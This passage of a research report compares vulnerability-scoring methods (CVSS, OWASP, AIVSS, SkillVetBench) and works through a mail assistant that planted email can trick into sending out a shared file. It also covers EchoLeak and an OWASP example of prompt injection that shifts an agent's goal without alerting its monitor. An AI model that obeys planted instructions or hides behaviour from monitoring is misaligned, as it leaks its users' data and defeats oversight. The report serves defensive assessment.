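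- Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.993
- Score = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, which rounds up to 8.6 (High)

A FIRST committee chose metric values for real vulnerabilities and sorted the vulnerabilities into severity groups. It then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched those groups. The committee accepted scores up to half a point outside a group's band. In FIRST's own example, a combination that the committee regarded as High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The constants in the formula therefore reflect the committee's opinion about combinations of categories, and none of them measures how often attacks succeed. The scores are also less exact than their decimal place suggests.

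### Three choices that change the answer

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about user interaction, Scope and attack complexity. These are the mail assistant's scores for every combination of the three, with the other choices fixed:

| User Interaction and Scope | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None, Unchanged | 7.5 High | 5.9 Medium |
| Required, Unchanged | 6.5 Medium | 5.3 Medium |
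| None, Changed | 8.6 High | 6.8 Medium |
| Required, Changed | 7.4 High | 6.1 Medium |

FIRST's test for **user interaction** is whether the attacker can succeed alone or whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" must participate. The mail assistant's user asked it to go through the new mail, and without that request the planted message would have stayed in the inbox, which favours Required. The case for None is that the user never opened the message or made any decision about it, and going through new mail is the product's ordinary job. If the assistant checked the inbox on a timer, None would clearly be right. For an assistant that waits for a request, the wording of version 3.1 leans towards Required, though this treats a routine request as if it were a mistake by the victim.

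**Scope.** A security authority is anything, such as an application or an operating system, that decides who may access a set of resources. Scope is arguably Changed because the flaw is in the assistant, while the stolen file is on a shared drive with its own access rules. FIRST counts a database as part of an application if it serves only that application, but the firm's shared drive serves everyone.

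The case for Unchanged is stronger. The assistant already has permission to read the drive, and FIRST's user guide covers a similar situation, in which an attacker exploits an application that has restricted access to resources shared across several security scopes. FIRST does not count this as a Scope change because a valid path across the boundary already exists. It also does not usually count the theft of database records through a faulty web application that shares the database's credentials.

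CVSS version 3.1 rates attack complexity as Low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success", and as High if the attack can't succeed at will and takes some measurable effort to prepare or execute. Ordinary exploits often work every time or not at all, but a planted message might work on one attempt and fail on the next with the same wording. One of FIRST's examples of High complexity is repeating an attack to win a race condition, which means getting the timing right by chance. A planted message that works one time in ten looks very similar, because the attacker may also have to repeat it until it succeeds.

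But a stranger can send ten messages almost as easily as one, and a program can send thousands. Choosing High would lower the mail assistant's score from 7.5 to 5.9, about as much as if the attacker had to defeat a serious technical defence. FIRST doesn't say how often an attack must succeed to count as repeatable. A reviewer who has measured the success rate should report it next to the vector, because messages that work 90 percent and 10 percent of the time can end up in the same category.

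### The same dispute over a real product

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, has at least two published CVSS 3.1 scores. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5 (High), with the vector worked through above. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) includes a copy of Microsoft's own record, which lists 9.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists 9.3 (Critical).

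The scores differ only because Microsoft's vector has a Changed Scope, which raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and a Low loss of integrity, which raises it from 8.6 to 9.3. A company that patches Critical flaws first would treat EchoLeak as an emergency if it used Microsoft's vector, but would patch it later if it used the other one.

Both vectors list User Interaction as None. Yet according to a post quoted on Intruder's page, the planted email had no effect until someone asked Copilot a routine question. This precedent supports choosing None for the mail assistant, despite the specification's wording. Studies with many scorers and many flaws are needed to show whether reviewers generally disagree this much.

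### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) revises all three of the disputed metrics. It removes Scope, and reviewers now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any *subsequent* systems that suffer harm. The separate ratings make the reasoning easier to see, but reviewers still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. One might treat the mail assistant and the files it can reach as a single vulnerable system and record a High loss for it. Another might treat the shared drive as a subsequent system, because it serves the whole firm, and record the High loss there.

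User Interaction can now be *None*, *Passive* or *Active*. *Active* means the victim does something specific and deliberate, such as dismissing a warning. *Passive* covers limited, involuntary contact with the attack, such as visiting a web page that someone has tampered with. Asking an assistant to go through the mail fits *Passive* well, and *None* can still be used for an assistant that runs on a timer.

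Version 4.0 also splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. The new Attack Complexity covers only the work of getting around defences, and FIRST explicitly excludes the number of attempts. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions in how the system happens to run, without which the attack "may succeed only occasionally". Race conditions now fall under this metric. A planted message that works one time in ten would therefore have Low Attack Complexity, and a reviewer could mark Attack Requirements as Present. Attack Complexity would be High if the attacker had to word the message to get past a prompt-injection filter.

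According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), one reason for the split was that defeating a defence and winning a race had received the same penalty, though defeating a defence is much harder. The vector now distinguishes them, but under the new scoring rules, otherwise identical flaws get the same score whether they have High complexity, special requirements or both.

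FIRST also replaced the equation. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million vectors once the optional threat and environmental metrics are included. The committee sorted them into 270 groups, and experts compared pairs of groups to judge which was worse. The committee then ranked the groups with Elo, the method chess federations use to rank players from game results. Five of the committee's more than 30 members marked where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the committee averaged their answers. A calculator now looks up the vector's group and makes a small adjustment for its position within it. This process is more systematic than adjusting a formula, but the number is still a summary of expert opinion about severity.

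### Severity, not risk

In its 2019 user guide, FIRST describes CVSS as a measure of severity that people should not use alone to assess risk. It added this warning after hearing concerns that people were using Base scores where they needed a full risk assessment. With version 4.0, FIRST introduced names that show which metrics went into a score. CVSS-B uses only the Base metrics, while CVSS-BTE adds the threat and environmental metrics, which FIRST says brings the score "much closer to 'Risk'".

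The payment card industry nevertheless adopted CVSS base scores as a test for merchants in September 2007. Merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. All eight of the mail assistant's scores would fail this test.

### The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

OWASP's method is meant to measure what the CVSS Base score leaves out. It starts from risk as likelihood times impact, and the reviewer rates both for a particular organisation. Likelihood has four factors about the attackers and four about the flaw, while impact has four technical factors and four business factors. Each factor has a short list of options, and each option has a number.

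The following ratings are one reviewer's plausible choices for the law firm and for the developer's test account.

| Factor | Law firm | Test account |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the attackers | Some technical skills (3) | Some technical skills (3) |
| Motive | High reward (9) | Low or no reward (1) |
| Opportunity | No access or resources needed (9) | Special access needed (4) |
| Size of the group | Anonymous internet users (9) | Developers (2) |
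| Ease of discovery | Easy (7) | Difficult (3) |
| Ease of exploit | Easy (5) | Easy (5) |
| Awareness of the flaw | Obvious (6) | Hidden (4) |
| Intrusion detection | Logged without review (8) | Logged and reviewed (3) |
| **Likelihood (average)** | **7.0 High** | **3.125 Medium** |
| Loss of confidentiality | Minimal critical data (6) | Minimal non-sensitive data (2) |
| Loss of integrity | Minimal (1) | Minimal (1) |
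| Loss of availability | Minimal (1) | Minimal (1) |
| Loss of accountability | Attacker possibly traceable (7) | Attacker fully traceable (1) |
| **Technical impact (average)** | **3.75 Medium** | **1.25 Low** |
| Financial damage | Significant effect on annual profit (7) | Less than the cost of a fix (1) |
| Reputation damage | Brand damage (9) | Minimal (1) |
| Non-compliance | Clear violation (5) | Minor violation (2) |
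| Privacy violation | One individual (3) | One individual (3) |
| **Business impact (average)** | **6.0 High** | **1.75 Low** |

An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to below 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. The reviewer then finds the overall rating in a second table:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
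| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

OWASP tells reviewers to use business impact if they have good information about it and technical impact if they don't. Based on business impact, the flaw is Critical at the law firm and Low on the test account. That difference is probably the most important fact about the flaw for someone deciding whether to switch the assistant off.

The rating depends on many small guesses, and changing one can change the result. Business impact at the law firm is exactly 6.0, the lowest value that counts as High. If the reviewer expected a loss of goodwill (5) instead of brand damage (9), the average would fall to 5.0 and the overall rating would drop from Critical to High. The rating would also be High if the reviewer knew nothing about the business and used technical impact instead.

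Averaging can also hide a serious loss. If an attacker stole every document in the firm but damaged nothing, interrupted nothing and was fully traceable, the technical impact would be (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3.0, barely Medium. CVSS adds up losses with diminishing returns instead of averaging them, so a High loss of confidentiality alone, with Scope unchanged, gives an impact of 3.6 out of a possible 5.9. At the low end, several OWASP factors have no option for "none", so the test account gets 3 for privacy even though its messages are about invented people.

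The skill factor is the most disputed. OWASP gives skilled attackers a 9 and unskilled ones a 1 because it reasons that a more capable group is more likely to succeed. But the mail assistant's flaw is worrying partly because almost anyone who can write an email could exploit it. A reviewer who accurately describes those attackers as having "some technical skills" lowers the likelihood score. OWASP also tells reviewers to assume the worst-case attacker. For the takeover bid, that might be a professional intruder working for a rival, which would raise the law firm's likelihood score from 7.0 to 7.75. At the top of the page, OWASP acknowledges years of debate about this weighting, refuses further edits on the subject and points readers to "more mature, popular, or well established" methods.

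OWASP doesn't present the numbers as precise. It considers a rough Low, Medium or High generally sufficient for likelihood, and its worked example uses values that aren't among the listed options, such as a motive of 2. It encourages organisations to add factors, weight them and adjust the scores until the results match the ratings of a team of experts. This tailoring makes the method more useful inside one company, but it also means that "High" ratings from different companies may rest on different scales.

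### What happens when researchers apply them to AI systems

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks on and defences for language model systems, and rated the severity of the threats with both CVSS and OWASP's method. OWASP's method usually gave the higher rating. It rated six threats Critical, while CVSS rated none that high.

The arithmetic may explain part of the mismatch. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that harms only confidentiality can't score above 8.6, even with the worst value for every remaining metric and however valuable the secret is. The same limit applies to a flaw that harms only integrity or only availability. Many attacks on language model systems mainly leak data, so they can't reach 9.0, the threshold for Critical, unless the reviewer also finds another kind of harm, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Under OWASP's method, a leak can be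 Critical if the business consequences are bad enough. Critical also means different things in the two methods, so two reviews of the same system may report six Critical threats and none, and this doesn't show that either method is wrong. To establish that, researchers would need an independent measure of how dangerous the threats are.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break*, found a different problem when they used CVSS 3.1 on a hypothetical healthcare assistant. CVSS gave similar exploitability values to three distinct kinds of attack: conventional attacks such as stealing passwords, attacks on the model itself, and attacks through manipulated prompts. They also cite Bahar and Wazan, who had found that the metrics vary too little when reviewers score individual attacks on language models.

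The compression is easy to reproduce. The four exploitability metrics allow only 48 combinations, and many attacks on AI systems share the combination of network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. A planted message in the mail assistant's inbox and a typed jailbreak on a public chatbot would both get 3.9 for exploitability, and an attempt to copy a model by querying it thousands of times might too, even though the three attacks need different skills and different defences.

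Nagaraja and Bahsi respond by scoring whole attack paths. They draw a tree with the attacker's goal, such as leaking patient records, at the top and the steps towards it below. Each step gets a CVSS exploitability score, taken from a similar published vulnerability or, if there is none, from stated assumptions. They then combine the scores along each path and recalculate them after adding defences. For the mail assistant, this would at least distinguish a path that needs one email from a path that first needs a stolen password. Nagaraja and Bahsi also use the combined scores to estimate how likely an attack is, but FIRST's definition doesn't support this use because exploitability covers only how easy an attack is.

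## Do scores designed for agents measure the risk better?

CVSS has no metric for whether a program acts on its own, remembers earlier sessions or takes orders in plain language. Two newer scores are meant to fill this gap. AIVSS, from OWASP, starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds points for traits like these. SkillVetBench, an academic project, rates skills with a separate agent score and shows it next to the CVSS score. Both draw a reviewer's attention to things CVSS leaves out, but so far there is little evidence that either measures risk better than CVSS does.

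### How AIVSS works

Ken Huang, who wrote MAESTRO, also leads the AIVSS project. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. This appears to be the latest version, although OWASP had planned to follow version 0.5 with version 1.0 "in the near future".

OWASP requires a CVSS 4.0 base score as the starting point and rules out version 3.1 scores, such as the mail assistant's 7.5. The reviewer then rates ten traits at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows plausible ratings for the mail assistant.

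| Trait | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud or database control | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured input only | Plain language for questions, not actions | Plain language drives planning and tool calls | 1 |
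| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Uses broad signals to make its own decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
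| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching of roles | Takes on new roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed setup | Can change its own prompt or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 |

The ratings add up to a trait sum between 0 and 10, which goes into two equations:

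- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (trait sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones that work in real use. By default, reviewers use 0.97 and 1.00. They round the result to the nearest tenth and apply the same severity bands as CVSS.

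One of OWASP's scored examples is a long-running online assistant. An attacker uses prompt injection to shift its goal gradually, until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring system. OWASP rates the attack's complexity as High and the losses of confidentiality and integrity as Low, for a CVSS score of only 2.1. The assistant's trait scores are 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy, and 0 for the rest, which add up to 6.5.

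- Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.981
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.981) × 1.00 = 7.081, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

The starting score of 2.1 is doubtful. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but in CVSS that metric covers people other than the attacker. If no one else has to take part, the rating should be None, which would raise the CVSS score and reduce the uplift.

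### The mail assistant's score

Suppose a reviewer has given the mail assistant's flaw a CVSS 4.0 base score of 7.0. The assistant gets one point each for autonomy, because it sends mail without approval; language, because a plain-language request triggers its tool calls; and persistence, because it remembers past sessions. Four other traits get half a point each, so the trait sum is 5.0.

- Uplift = (10 − 7.0) × 0.50 × 0.97 = 1.455
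- AIVSS = (7.0 + 1.455) × 1.00 = 8.455, which rounds to 8.5 (High)

Some of the half points are debatable. In OWASP's scoring, a 0.5 for tools is for an agent under tight limits, but the mail assistant can write to any address. A 1 for tools is for access such as cloud control, which is far more powerful than email. For non-determinism, a 0.5 is for agents with strict guardrails, but the assistant's main fault is a missing check. Raising all four half points to 1 would bring the score to 9.0, which is Critical.

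The range of scores would be wider if some reviewers were stricter or more lenient on every trait. Lowering every rating by half a point, where the scale allows, gives a trait sum of 1.5 and a score of 7.4, while raising them the same way gives a trait sum of 8.5 and a score of 9.5.

Mitigation changes the score more. With the original ratings, partial mitigation lowers it to 7.0, still just within the High range, and strong mitigation lowers it to 5.7, which is Medium.

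### Version 0.5 gave very different scores

Comparing AIVSS scores requires knowing which version produced them, because the older formula is still in use. In August 2026, *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues) applied version 0.5 to 48 threats against Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The paper averaged the CVSS score and the trait sum, then multiplied the average by the threat and mitigation factors. The paper's ten traits included goal-driven planning, while version 0.8 has language instead.

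With the same CVSS score and trait sum, the mail assistant would score (7.0 + 5.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 5.8 (Medium) under the old formula, compared with 8.5 under the new one.

The change is even larger for one of the payment threats, in which an attacker reuses a valid payment authorisation. Aviv and colleagues gave it a CVSS score of 8.9 and, for a system with a single shopping agent, a trait sum of 4.0. The old formula combined these into a score of 6.3 (Medium), whereas the new one would give 9.3 (Critical) if the trait sum stayed the same.

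In the old formula, a trait sum below the CVSS score lowered the result, so a severe flaw in an agent with few of the ten traits could score lower than the same flaw in ordinary software. Version 0.8 corrects this by allowing traits only to raise the score. But the payment threat's rating moved by two severity bands without any new evidence about how dangerous the threat is.

### The case for adding points

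OWASP argues that the same flaw does more harm in an agent than in ordinary software, and calls planning, tool use and memory "force multipliers". An agent can combine several weaknesses to reach a goal. It also acts on plain language, so a harmful sentence can affect other systems.

OWASP illustrates this with SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and assumes a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent could also read the database, interpret the data and email it to a competitor. AIVSS would rate the flaw Critical in any agent with a trait sum of 5 or more.

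The uplift is also meant to help the owner choose a remedy. When it is much larger than the CVSS score, as in the example that went from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP advises restricting the agent as well as patching the flaw. The owner could limit what the agent does on its own, remove tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. A CVSS score alone wouldn't prompt the owner to consider these restrictions. They are good advice for prompt injection, which developers find hard to eliminate from the model.

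The weakness in this case is that CVSS already counts some of the same things. The mail assistant's flaw causes a serious loss of confidentiality only because the assistant has a tool for sending files, so the reviewer counts that tool in both the base score and the uplift. OWASP's instructions make this overlap likely because they tell reviewers to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when rating the harm to other systems in CVSS. In its example of tool misuse, OWASP rates that harm High because the agent is connected to internal development tools, then also gives the agent a full point for access to them.

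The score also falls only slightly when owners follow the advice if the CVSS score is already high. If the mail assistant's developer required approval for every message, its autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, but its score would fall only from 8.5 to 8.2, which is still High. The reviewer could instead record the approval step as strong mitigation, which would give 5.7, or count it in both places, which would give 5.5. Both of those scores are Medium, so the flaw's severity rating depends on where the reviewer records the safeguard.

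### Limits of the formula

The more agent-like a system is, the less the severity of the flaw matters. With a trait sum of 9 and the default multipliers, the formula simplifies to:

- AIVSS = 8.73 + 0.127 × CVSS

With a trait sum of 9, one CVSS point moves the result by only 0.127. After rounding, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is Critical. The goal manipulation flaw, which OWASP gave a CVSS score of 2.1, would reach 9.0. Even a CVSS score of 0, which means the flaw does no harm, would produce 8.7. A trait sum of 9 is not an extreme assumption, because OWASP uses it for tool misuse, the first of its ten examples.

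| OWASP's example | CVSS 4.0 | Trait sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
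| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The CVSS scores span all four severity bands, from Low to Critical, while the AIVSS scores place seven flaws in Critical and three in High. OWASP tells reviewers to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so AIVSS gives no order of priority for the seven Critical flaws. Under CVSS, three of the seven were Critical, three High and one Medium.

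OWASP also writes that AIVSS can "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings. In its own examples, only cascading failures and identity impersonation change places, and they end up a tenth of a point apart in the same band. A review of a single agent may show no reordering at all. If every finding has the same trait ratings, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, AIVSS keeps the CVSS order, apart from ties caused by rounding.

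The order of findings can change when their trait ratings differ, and OWASP wants a separate uplift for each flaw. But most of its trait descriptions concern the agent rather than the flaw. The supply chain example gets 0 for language because plain language plays no part in the attack, whatever the agent's design. By that reasoning, the mail assistant should get 0 for persistence, since a planted message can work the first time the assistant reads it, and its score would then be 8.2.

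Evidence of real attacks barely changes the score. Moving from a demonstrated exploit to active exploitation raises the threat multiplier by 0.03, which can add at most 0.3 to the score. The mail assistant scores 8.5 with either multiplier. OWASP defends this by arguing that many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and that attackers can use AI to turn a published demonstration into a working exploit. That may be true about the ease of an attack, but an owner deciding what to fix today would still want to know whether anyone is using it.

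The mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, so strong mitigation (a factor of 0.67) caps every score at 6.7 out of 10. A single judgement that mitigation is strong would lower OWASP's orchestration example from 10.0 (Critical) to 6.7 (Medium). Partial mitigation caps scores at 8.3, which also rules out a Critical rating. OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", but strong mitigation lowers the mail assistant's score below its CVSS score of 7.0.

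OWASP guards against careless use of the lower factors by requiring reviewers to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate otherwise. However, the scale doesn't define how many attacks a defence must stop to count as strong. The defences in *STRIDE-AI* let 15 percent of attacks through, and a reviewer could reasonably rate them strong or partial.

OWASP acknowledges some of these problems. It calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor", chosen by agreement among the designers, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. It also warns that the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10, so reviewers shouldn't average scores across findings or rely on the decimals. The formula still subtracts, multiplies and adds these numbers, as many risk scores do. OWASP is also drafting a decision-tree method for use alongside AIVSS.

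Relying on the bands solves only part of the problem, because a small change in how a reviewer scores one trait can move a flaw into a different band. With partial mitigation, the mail assistant scores 7.0, which is High. If the reviewer lowered any one trait by half a point, it would score 6.9, which is Medium.

### SkillVetBench

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) rates skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users. A language model, called the judge, reads each skill's instructions, scripts and settings without running them, then rates the skill from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions.

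| Dimension | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | No free text affects what the skill does | User text goes straight into the instructions | 2 |
| Data gravity | Public data | Health records, private keys or similar secrets | 1.5 |
| Action irreversibility | Read-only | Permanent actions, such as deleting files or sending messages | 1.5 |
| Blast radius | Harms only the user's own resources | Harms outside systems or third parties | 2 |
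| Chain amplification | No more dangerous alongside other skills | Makes other skills far more dangerous | 2 |

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) is the weighted sum divided by 2.7, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 10. The weights are the designers' choice. Hossain and colleagues work through an invented skill that searches a mailbox and deletes messages. It gets 3 for instruction fidelity risk, 2 for data gravity, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for blast radius and 2 for chain amplification:

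- SARS = (6 + 3 + 4.5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 2.7 = 7.2 (High)

A reviewer could reasonably give the mail assistant the same five ratings. If the reviewer also counted the law firm's client as a third party, the assistant's blast radius would be 3 and its score 8.7.

The judge also chooses the CVSS 4.0 categories, though its instructions fix the attack vector at Network and the attack complexity at Low for every skill. Ordinary code then calculates both scores. This prevents arithmetic mistakes by the model and lets anyone check how a rating led to a score, but it can't correct a bad rating. In one example, a skill that controls a Windows desktop scored 10.0 on CVSS and 8.0 on SARS. The judge's CVSS vector recorded that attackers were already exploiting the skill, which a model can't establish just by reading the skill.

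The results also depend heavily on which model acts as the judge. Across four models, the average SARS score ranged from 1.7 with Mixtral-8x7B to 5.6 with a small Llama model. The reported share of skills with vulnerabilities ranged from 35 to 95 percent, but the top figure, from Qwen2.5-32B, may be a count reported as a percentage. The project's public leaderboard gives the same average scores for that model but a vulnerability rate of 79.2 percent of 120 evaluations, which is 95 skills. All four judges are older open models, so stronger current ones might agree more closely.

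Unlike AIVSS, SkillVetBench keeps its agent score separate from CVSS. Hossain and colleagues argue that a combined number would hide the cases where the two scores disagree, which are the most informative for a reviewer. Their main example comes from a set of 78 skills labelled malicious and 22 labelled benign. The malicious skills that expose data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS, and those that bring in untrusted outside software averaged 2.30. Both averages count as Low on CVSS, but the judge labelled all nine of these skills Suspicious.

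"Suspicious" is a separate verdict by the judge and not a SARS severity band. The papers list average ratings for each dimension, and putting them into the formula gives these averages:

| Category | Skills | Average CVSS | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 9 | 4.54 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 27 | 4.16 | 6.3 |
| Privilege abuse | 4 | 4.08 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 19 | 3.57 | 5.7 |
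| Unsafe file operations | 10 | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 1.84 | 5.1 |
| No issue | 22 | 0.00 | 1.7 |

SARS gives every malicious category a higher average score than CVSS does, but it ranks the categories in almost exactly the same order. The two categories that CVSS supposedly underrates most also rank last on SARS. At the category level, SARS therefore raises the scores but adds little information about which kinds of skill are worse. The two systems could still differ more on individual skills than these averages suggest.

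On the public leaderboard, by contrast, more evaluations were High or Critical under CVSS than under SARS (164 versus 48 of 1,299).

### How well do the labels hold up?

The claim that CVSS underrates some dangerous skills depends on those skills really being dangerous. The labels come from a companion paper by an overlapping team, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 78 skills "confirmed-malicious". However, its appendix describes all 100 skills in the set as ones that the marketplace's own review system had labelled malicious, suspicious or benign. A suspicious label is weaker than confirmation, and the marketplace's review is one of the things SkillVetBench is meant to improve on.

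The companion paper also states that public scanners had already flagged all 78 malicious samples. In its results, VirusTotal flagged 15 and ClawScan 29, so the two together flagged at most 44. Other scanners may have flagged the rest, but the figures are hard to reconcile with labels that came from these two scanners.

According to both papers, SkillVetBench flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the benign ones. The set is small, so the true error rates could be higher even if every label is right. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the miss rate could be about 5 percent, and their figures are consistent with a false alarm rate of about 15 percent. One of their tables also lists a precision of 0.96, which is impossible with no false alarms.

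Running the skills provided a better check, but the companion study did this for only ten, chosen from those that both the judge and a marketplace scanner had flagged. It ran them in an isolated copy of OpenClaw and upgraded a skill from Suspicious to Malicious only if the logs showed harmful behaviour that the team could trace to that skill. Six skills were upgraded, five in command injection and one in memory poisoning, the two categories that both CVSS and SARS ranked highest.

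None of the nine skills in the data exposure and supply chain categories met it. They may still be dangerous, since the team ran so few skills and a harmful one can stay inactive during a test. But the claim that CVSS underrates them is based on the judge's reading and the marketplace's labels, not on a confirmed attack.

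## Would two reviewers give the same score?

CVSS and AIVSS use fixed formulas to calculate a score from a reviewer's choices, so two reviewers get different scores only when they judge the flaw differently. A scoring method is *reliable* if different reviewers, or one reviewer on different days, reach the same score. Reliable scores can still be wrong, but if one reviewer rates a flaw Low and another rates it Critical in the same setting, at least one of them has misjudged it.

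### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of findings that two reviewers rate the same. It can be high by chance when both reviewers give most findings the same rating. If two reviewers each picked 90 of 100 findings at random to rate High and rated the rest Medium, they would still agree on about 82 findings (81 that both rate High and 1 that both rate Medium).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

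- Kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Here are two pairs of reviewers who both agree on 84 findings out of 100:

| | Each rates 90 as High | Each rates 50 as High |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The pair with a kappa of 0.11 may agree mainly because both reviewers usually choose High. But kappa can also understate agreement. If nearly all the findings really are High, a few mistakes by careful reviewers will push it close to zero. Researchers therefore often report several measures, including some that count High against Critical as a smaller disagreement than Low against Critical.

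To test one person's consistency, researchers show them the same flaw again after enough time for them to forget their first answer.

### What 196 CVSS users chose

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score flaws from short written descriptions. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and each scored four of eight flaws with version 3.1. The study focused on three metrics that experienced scorers had said often cause arguments, and compared the answers with FIRST's published guidance.

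| Metric | Flaw | Answer under FIRST's guidance | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF opened in Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Attack Vector | Interception of a banking app's traffic | Network | About 60% |
| User Interaction | Malicious script in a link that the victim clicks | Required | 76% |
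| User Interaction | Malicious script stored on a page that the victim visits | Required | 58% |
| Scope | Both script flaws | Changed | About 40% |
| Scope | The two PDF flaws and a database flaw | Unchanged | About 60% |

For Scope, about 60 percent of participants chose Unchanged for all five flaws, whether or not it was correct, so their answers hardly depended on the flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 0 when answers are as scattered as random choices and 1 when everyone agrees. It was below 0.1 for every Scope question and 0.02 for User Interaction on the stored script.

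The stored script closely resembles the mail assistant's flaw, because in both cases the attacker plants something that takes effect when the victim does something routine. If reviewers of the mail assistant split in the same proportions on User Interaction and Scope, made the two choices independently and agreed on everything else, two of them would give the same score only about 27 percent of the time. They would give the same severity band about 55 percent of the time.

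Each participant also scored a missing precaution, such as a web server that reveals its version number. This makes an attack easier to plan but does no damage by itself, so its CVSS score should be 0. Fewer than 10 percent of participants gave it a 0. One said they had picked an obviously unsuitable attack vector to force the score down to Low. Reviews of agents often list missing precautions too, such as incomplete logs, and reviewers may be just as divided about how to score them.

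These results probably overstate the disagreement in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws they expected to cause trouble, and the participants worked alone from descriptions a few sentences long. At work, scorers usually know more about the product, and 55 percent of the participants said colleagues always or often review their scores.

### The same people nine months later

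Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen before. Sixty-eight percent of them put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band than they had the first time.

| Flaw | People | Same band | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored script | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
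| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie protection | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed band. They moved up about as often as down, so the group had not simply become stricter. The changes also don't seem to come from a few careless people. About 68 percent of people changed at least one of their two ratings, as expected if every repeat rating had an independent 43 percent chance of changing.

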